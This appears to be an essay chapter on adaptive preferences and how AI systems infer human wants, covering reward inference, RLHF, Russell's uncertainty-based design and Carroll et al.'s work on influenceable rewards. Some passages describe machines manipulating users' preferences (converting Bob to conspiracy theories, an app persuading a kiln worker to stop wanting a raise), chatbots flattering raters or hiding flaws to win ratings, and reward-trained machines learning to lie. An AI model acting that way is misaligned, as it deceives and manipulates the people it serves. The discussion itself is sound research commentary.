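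People who distrust planners will favour cash. The parents know whose roof leaks and whose child is ill, and Rizzo and Whitman would say the charity doesn't. Sugden's reasoning also seems to support cash, but a family can't buy a place at a school that doesn't exist, and $300 won't build one. Each father might be willing to contribute to a school if the others did, but sensibly buy a cow if he isn't sure they will. Cash may also end up with whoever is strongest in the household. Khader warns that having her own money doesn't necessarily give a woman more power, and that a wife who starts to earn may face more violence at home.

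Nussbaum would lean towards the school, because education is on her list and the girls can't wait until they are adults to choose it. A believer in nudges might pay the cash at the start of the school year and suggest that families spend it on lessons, but only if the parents want their daughters to study and keep putting it off. Jaggar would ask how a school came to be the alternative to cash, and why a foreign charity is deciding whether girls in this village have a school. If the government has closed its own schools to repay foreign lenders, those lenders may need correction more than the villagers do.

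Khader would first find out why nobody asked for a school. The road may be dangerous, and then the girls need a bus as much as a classroom. Families may be unable to spare the girls' labour. Or the parents may never have imagined that anyone would build a school there, just as the villagers in Andhra Pradesh didn't ask for clean water until a programme told them about it. The parents' silence is weak evidence that they don't care about schooling, since most people in the Benin survey called sending children to school essential, and even the poorest parents in Doba had high hopes for their oldest child's education.

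Donors can also be wrong about what poor people would put first. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight surveyed poor people in Ghana and Kenya for GiveWell, an American group that recommends charities. GiveWell had relied largely on its staff's judgement to compare saving a life with raising an income. Respondents gave more weight than GiveWell had to saving lives, especially those of young children. Some chose a life-saving programme for their community over any amount of cash offered.

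These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the Kenyan families who walked to protected springs seemed to put a much lower value on preventing a child's death. People may have told IDinsight's interviewers what sounded right. They may also have sincerely wanted one thing for their community and another when spending their own money.

That difference could decide whether the village gets the school or the cash. Suppose 120 families have daughters of the right age and would each give up as much as $400 for the school, while the other 80 would give nothing. In a vote, the school wins by 120 to 80. If the charity instead adds up what the families would give, the school is worth $48,000, less than the $60,000 in cash. Neither method counts the school's value to the girls, except to the extent that their parents would pay for it. The $400 a poor family would give also depends partly on how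 little money it has, not only on how much it cares about the school.

So the charity should put both offers to the village and ask mothers and daughters, as well as fathers, in private which they prefer. If children are going hungry, the case for giving cash first is strong, and Davies's concern for people who find life intolerable supports it. If no children are going hungry and the girls want to study, their parents' preference for cash shouldn't settle the question.

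Suppose the school opens and a sixteen-year-old says she doesn't want to go. She may be afraid of failing, or she may know that her mother can't manage without her. A teacher can find out the reason and perhaps help with either problem. If she would simply rather learn weaving from her aunt, the teacher could ask her to try a term and promise to keep a place for her the following year. Forcing her to attend would be much harder to defend at sixteen than at seven.

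## What can a machine learn about people's wants from their behaviour?

A teacher can ask a sixteen-year-old why she would rather weave than study, but a program that recommends jobs or courses to millions of people usually has to go by what they clicked on, accepted or turned down. Engineers use reward inference to estimate numerically what each person values from these records, so that the program can act on the estimates. The estimates will also reflect any hardship that shaped people's choices.

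### From choices to numbers

The engineer starts by supposing that each option has a utility for the person, a number that is higher the more she wants it. People don't always pick what they want most, so the engineer assumes only that they pick better options more often. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to the exponential of its utility, U(c). To get the probability itself, the engineer divides by the total for all the options on offer, here c, x and y:

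P(c) = e^(βU(c)) / (e^(βU(c)) + e^(βU(x)) + e^(βU(y))).

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person picks what she values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that at β = 0 she chooses at random, and that as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. The engineer then looks for the utilities that would have made the recorded choices most likely. Kremer and colleagues used much the same reasoning to estimate the value of clean water from how far people walked for it.

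Take the woman who stays at home rather than work at the brick kiln. The organiser thinks she would like a factory job (hypothesis A), and her husband thinks she would rather be at home (hypothesis B). The engineer gives the two hypotheses these utilities:

| | Factory | Home | Kiln |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

She starts with A and B equally likely and sets β at 1. While the only options are home and the kiln, the woman has a 73 per cent chance of staying at home under both hypotheses. Each choice is equally likely under both, so the odds are still even after twenty years.

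Now a factory starts hiring. The two hypotheses give different probabilities for what she will do next:

| | Factory | Home | Kiln |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A is true | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| If B is true | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

If she takes the factory job, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.31), or about 0.68. If she stays at home or goes to the kiln, the probability of B rises to about 0.67. The increase is the same for both choices because the evidence against A is that she passed up the factory.

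One choice is weak evidence. She would have to take the factory job five times in a row to raise A to 0.98, and that figure is right only if she decides afresh each morning. If she goes back on Tuesday mainly because she went on Monday, the engineer learns less from the repeated choice.

The result also depends on the engineer's choice of β. If β is 3, her choosing the factory once would raise A to 0.84, because a woman who rarely makes mistakes is unlikely to have picked it by accident. Her choices can't show which β is right, because β and U appear in the formula only as a product. Someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly therefore leaves the same record as someone who cares less but chooses carefully.

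Neither choice shows whether she would want factory work after trying it. Suppose the engineer splits hypothesis B into two versions. In one, the factory would still be worth 0.5 to the woman after a month there, and in the other she would come to value it at 2. Both versions give the same probabilities for her choice today, so if she stays at home, each becomes more likely by the same amount. The engineer can tell them apart only if she gets to work at the factory for a month.

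The formula also fits adaptive preferences badly. It gives each option one fixed utility, whatever else is on offer, so home is 2.7 times as likely as the kiln both before and after the factory opens. But an adaptive preference depends on what is out of reach. A woman who tolerated the kiln when she had no prospect of anything better may find it unbearable once she has seen the factory. An engineer who fits one set of utilities to both periods will treat part of her behaviour as error, even though her wants have changed.

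Developers of language models use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers infer which qualities those people value and train the model to produce answers that would score well. So the difficulties with the woman's choice of work also arise when someone chooses between two replies.

### Her mistakes or her values?

The engineer got this far by assuming that people tend to choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what she could conclude without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases and blind spots. Her behaviour π results from the two together:

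p(R) = π.

Suppose an observer could predict everything Jayamma will ever do. He would know π exactly, but for any reward function he cared to name, some planner would produce the same behaviour. Here are four accounts of why she works at the kiln and doesn't complain about her wage:

| What she values | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Equal pay | Sensibly, given that she sees no chance of getting it |
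| The life she has, at her present wage | Sensibly |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| The opposite of everything she gets | Perversely, always doing what she values least |

Nobody believes the last two. An observer might hope to rule them out by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and found that this doesn't help. The habit theory is one of the simplest, because its program needs little more than a description of what Jayamma does. The perverse theory is about as short as the sensible one it reverses. Let −p be the planner that does with any set of values what p would do with their opposites. Then

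−p(−R) = p(R),

so two minus signs turn a woman who sensibly pursues what she wants into one who wants the reverse and defeats herself every time. A believable theory takes a longer program, because it has to describe how real people go wrong. The argument does depend on the programming language being a reasonable one, and nobody has a precise account of what makes a language reasonable.

Offering more options, which helped with the factory, doesn't help here. If the woman takes the factory job, the observer can still say that she is perverse and now hates the factory most of all. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that engineers need "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they err. Engineers can't get these from observation, they say. Without any such assumptions, a machine risks doing very badly, because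 whatever it does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

This is less alarming in ordinary life. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. We all assume, for example, that a man drinking petrol has made a mistake. The first two rows of the table are more troublesome because reasonable people disagree about them. Baber would choose the first, and Nussbaum was closer to the second. Engineers take a side when they choose the machine's assumptions, before it records any choices. An engineer who assumes that wants are stable and that people act on them sensibly will get Baber's answer, while one who allows that people may want less when their prospects are poor may get Nussbaum's.

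### Learning from unequal lives

Most engineers assume that people choose fairly sensibly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, objects that a machine guided by people's choices may then treat the effects of injustice as wishes. He cites Sen on how people adapt to having few opportunities, and warns that a machine relying on their preferences could act on data that reflect "entrenched discrimination".

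An app that finds people work might decide what pay to ask for by looking at the offers earlier users accepted. If women from the kilns have accepted less than men, the app will ask for less on behalf of the next woman. She takes what she can get, and the app counts her acceptance as further evidence that women are satisfied with low pay.

Gabriel blames adaptation, but this would happen even if Baber were right and all these women wanted the men's wage, because they would accept the low offer out of need for the money. So the objection holds whether hardship has changed what the women want or only what they can get.

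Gabriel considers whether a machine could instead go by what people would want if they were rational and informed. Engineers would then have to correct the preferences they observe, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself or others. The machine could also go by people's interests, such as health, education and security. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want, but interests don't settle whose claims come first when those claims conflict. He favours moral principles, chosen by a process that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. If the app followed a principle of equal pay for equal work, it would ask for the men's wage without anyone having to find out what the women want.

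### A machine that isn't sure

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises three design principles from his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A machine that is unsure what the woman with the factory offer prefers does better by leaving the decision to her. Suppose it gives hypotheses A and B even odds. If it has to place her without asking, it sends her to the factory, which is worth 1.25 on average (half of 2 plus half of 0.5), while home is worth 1. But there is an even chance that she would rather be at home. If it lets her pick whichever option she values more, she gets 2 if A is true and 1 if B is true, for an average of 1.5. Researchers working with Russell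 have shown in a similar way that a machine uncertain about a person's preferences has no reason to stop her from switching it off.

This protects the woman from the machine's mistakes but not from her own. In the basic version of Russell's model, the human knows what she values, though other researchers have extended it to people who don't. If she values the factory at 0.5 now but would value it at 2 after a month, she will choose to stay at home, and the machine will become more confident that home suits her.

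Another feature of Russell's approach is more useful to people who have adapted. He reports that even a machine with no knowledge of a person's preferences will tend to take "empowering" actions, which add to what she can do. Such a machine might find a factory willing to hire women before it had any evidence that they wanted to work there. But it will also tend to interfere as little as possible with things whose value it hasn't learned, so in a village where nobody complains about the kiln's wages, it might leave the wages as they are.

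*Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, reprints a book passage in which Russell rejects putting a single set of values into machines. He wants them to predict which life each person would prefer, using a separate model for every person on Earth, and to treat the predictions as highly uncertain and incomplete. This works if a woman already has a preference that the machine hasn't discovered, but Salma has none to discover, because her preference depends on whether she studies or travels first. A machine might give teaching and trading a probability of one half each and look for more evidence, but nothing it learned about her at nineteen would settle which she would prefer.

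Russell acknowledges that changing preferences are a problem for his approach. In slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he listed "Plastic/adaptive preferences" among the complications of dealing with real people. In his later essay, he calls the plasticity of preferences an open problem and divides it in two. Philosophers have to work out how to decide for someone whose preferences change, and engineers have to make sure machines gain nothing by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

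### What would a good adviser do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences should not be the general aim, because people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and the same person may want different things in different settings. Inferring a reward function can still work for a narrow task in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale, such as time against cost on a journey. A general assistant, in their view, should instead meet the standards of its role, which everyone with a stake in it should help to negotiate.

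Holding a program to the standard of a good careers adviser would avoid some of the hardest questions about adaptation. A good adviser tells a client what other people earn for the same work, even if she seems content with her wage. He doesn't have to decide whether she has adapted, is hiding her anger or really doesn't care about money. A program that met this standard would tell Jayamma about the men's wage without an engineer having to infer that she wanted it.

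But accepted standards can reflect injustice. A matchmaking program that followed the standards of matchmakers in Clara's community would look for wives who defer to their husbands. Negotiation may not correct this. The kiln owner has a stake in how programs advise his workers and will probably ask for more than the workers do. Sen's reliance on public discussion has the same weakness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention procedures that give priority to the worst off, which could help if the organisers don't judge who is worst off by who complains most.

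### Machines that change what people want

Once the machine does more than watch, for example by recommending jobs or answering questions, it can change the wants it is supposed to learn. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a model in which each of the machine's actions can alter both the world and the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so an action that is good by her values today can be bad by them next month.

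In one of their examples, a machine can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate the first showing, which scores −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing would score +100. If the machine adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, three showings total +100, so it scores highest by converting him whenever there is time for at least three. Before the conversion, Bob would want the machine never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but afterwards he would want it never to stop.

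Most people will side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. Suppose the machine gives reading lessons to a man who hates the first one and loves the rest. The mathematics is the same, but most of us now side with the man he becomes. So we can't tell from the model alone whether the machine has educated someone or manipulated him.

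Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count when a person's wants change. Each tells the machine what to maximise or what limits to respect, and each has a weakness:

| Name | What the machine goes by | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | What she wants at each moment | It can gain by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | What she wants at the end | It can do anything to her that she will end up approving of |
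| Initial reward | What she wants at the start | It can hold her to wants she would have outgrown, or make her miserable for their sake |
| Natural shifts reward | What she would have wanted at each moment without the machine | It can't help her improve on those wants, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | What she wants at each moment, as long as her wants develop as they would have without it | It may be able to do almost nothing |
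| Myopic reward | What she wants now, ignoring the future | It is less capable, and can still influence her harmfully |
| Privileged reward | One set of wants chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Only what every possible version of her rates at least as well as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only thing they all accept |

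A machine that goes by what people want at the start can keep them in lives they come to dislike, even though this approach sounds safest because it seems to give the machine no incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will dislike it, but a machine that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, ignoring the change it caused in what he wants. If his initial wants had been adaptive, the machine could have kept him resigned in the same way.

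Judging by what people want at the end gives the machine the most freedom. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn a high rating by flattering the rater or hiding a weakness in its answer. Researchers have found that real chatbots flatter people, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

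Whether a machine gains by influencing someone can also depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a kiln owner installs an app that earns points according to how workers rate their day. One woman usually rates hers 5. The app could spend three days persuading her to stop wanting a pay rise. She would rate those days 0 and every later day 6. Over 18 days, the app would earn 90 points whether it persuaded her or left her alone. Over any longer period, it would earn more by persuading her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward is higher after the influence than it could ever be without it, a machine that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will influence the person.

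A program that maximises only today's clicks has the opposite fault. It will keep choosing misleading headlines, because they get clicks today even though they make readers trust the site less next month. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer planning periods partly to avoid this.

Several of the eight approaches judge the machine against what would have happened without it. That makes sense for Bob, who was doing well before the machine arrived. But if the machine leaves Jayamma alone, she may spend another twenty years at the kiln and come to expect even less. A machine that must not alter the course of her wants would preserve any adaptation that has already happened. Because θ includes beliefs, even telling her what the men earn would count as influencing her.

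The last approach in the table, ParetoUD, handles her better. Write EU_θ(π) for how good a course of action π looks by the values of θ. The machine may follow π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ she could reach.

Among the courses that pass, the machine chooses one that can't be improved for one version of her without becoming worse for another. This resembles the rule for Salma's informed selves and has a similar weakness. If telling Jayamma about the men's wage could turn her into someone who wishes she had never heard of it, that possible self may have a veto, in which case the machine doesn't tell her and she stays as she is.

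Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the machine already knows how people's wants will change, which no real machine does. Their deliberately simple examples show that each approach can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other through changes of mind all the time without having solved the problem. That is true, but a program can make the same mistake with millions of people, where a friend would harm only one.

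### Judging how wants change

Bob's case suggests asking how a want came about as well as whether it is satisfied. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make this the main aim. They argue that preferences come in layers, from passing urges through practical goals to a person's sense of who she is and her basic values. All of these change, and people form them partly through what they do and the tools they use. Even measuring a preference can alter it. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when doctors tell them how many patients survive than when doctors tell them how many die.

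Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern the influence that machines are bound to have. They think a person's wants should develop coherently, from accurate beliefs, without manipulation, and in a way she endorses on reflection. Where designers are unsure what is good for her, the machine should leave her better able to act for herself. These conditions would stop the machine from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his new wants would rest on false beliefs. They would let it tell Jayamma what the men earn, which some of Carroll's eight approaches would not allow.

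The conditions are less decisive about Clara. One program might lead her to want her own bank account, and another might make her more devoted to the marriage she has. If neither program lied to her and she endorsed the result after thinking about it, both seem to meet most of the conditions. That may be right if there is no fact about which marriage she really wants. The requirement to leave her better able to act favours the bank account, but an engineer has to believe that independence matters before counting the account as an improvement.

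Kanwal and Tran also accept that institutions sometimes ought to shape people's preferences. They mention anti-smoking programmes, and feminist scholars who refuse to take preferences formed under inequality at face value. They call such shaping a response to "distorted preferences". But someone has to judge which preferences are distorted, and Baber, Nussbaum and Khader disagree even about Jayamma's.

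### Does the outside judge come back?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think it is a mistake to align machines with the preferences people actually have. People say they want accurate information, but they share false stories faster than true ones. They say they value honesty, but they give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan want machines to serve what people hope for when they reflect, and they set a minimum standard that no preference can override. Under that standard, a machine should solve the user's problem competently while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above that minimum, it can adapt to different cultures and views about what matters most.

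They share Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' doubts about satisfying preferences, but they don't trust negotiation to replace it. They warn that if the people negotiating have bad values, a fair procedure may endorse those values. They therefore offer a list of requirements, as Nussbaum does, but their list describes how a machine should behave rather than what a person needs.

Suppose Jayamma asks an assistant how to manage on her wage. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines what counts as a good result, so a competent assistant helps her with her budget. If she asks whether the men earn more, it has to tell her the truth. If she doesn't ask, the minimum standard may not require the assistant to bring it up. In that case no outsider has judged what she really wants, but her adaptation also stays as it was.

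The outside judge has a larger role when people disagree about the assistant itself. Clara's community might reflect carefully and decide that it wants an assistant that tells wives their kind of marriage is the only kind that lasts. Kazeev and Phan would refuse, because the claim is false. They would be overruling Clara about what the assistant may tell her, but not about how she lives. Their refusal is easier to justify than judging her marriage, since anyone can check whether other kinds of marriage last without knowing what she would want in another life.

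Kazeev and Phan justify the minimum standard by arguing that some values lead to corruption, extreme inequality or collapse, so machines shouldn't simply adopt whatever values they find. They are therefore judging whole societies by standards that some members of those societies would reject. The requirement of lawfulness may also work against people with few options. In a country where a wife needs her husband's permission to take a job, a law-abiding assistant might refuse to help her apply without it. Kazeev and Phan say their argument doesn't assume every law is just, but they treat unjust laws as a separate problem, when for a woman in that position they are the main problem.

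Kazeev and Phan are more careful about paternalism. A machine that developers reward for good results, rather than for approval, may learn to lie. If it predicted that a woman would be happier at the factory, it could exaggerate the pay to persuade her to go. They call this the "paternalism loophole", and close it by ruling out deception however much good it would do. The machine may still choose what to emphasise and when to mention it, as an honest doctor does, which leaves a good deal of room for influence. A job service could put the factory at the top of every woman's list and the kiln at the bottom without lying, and whoever decided on that order would be judging what the women want.
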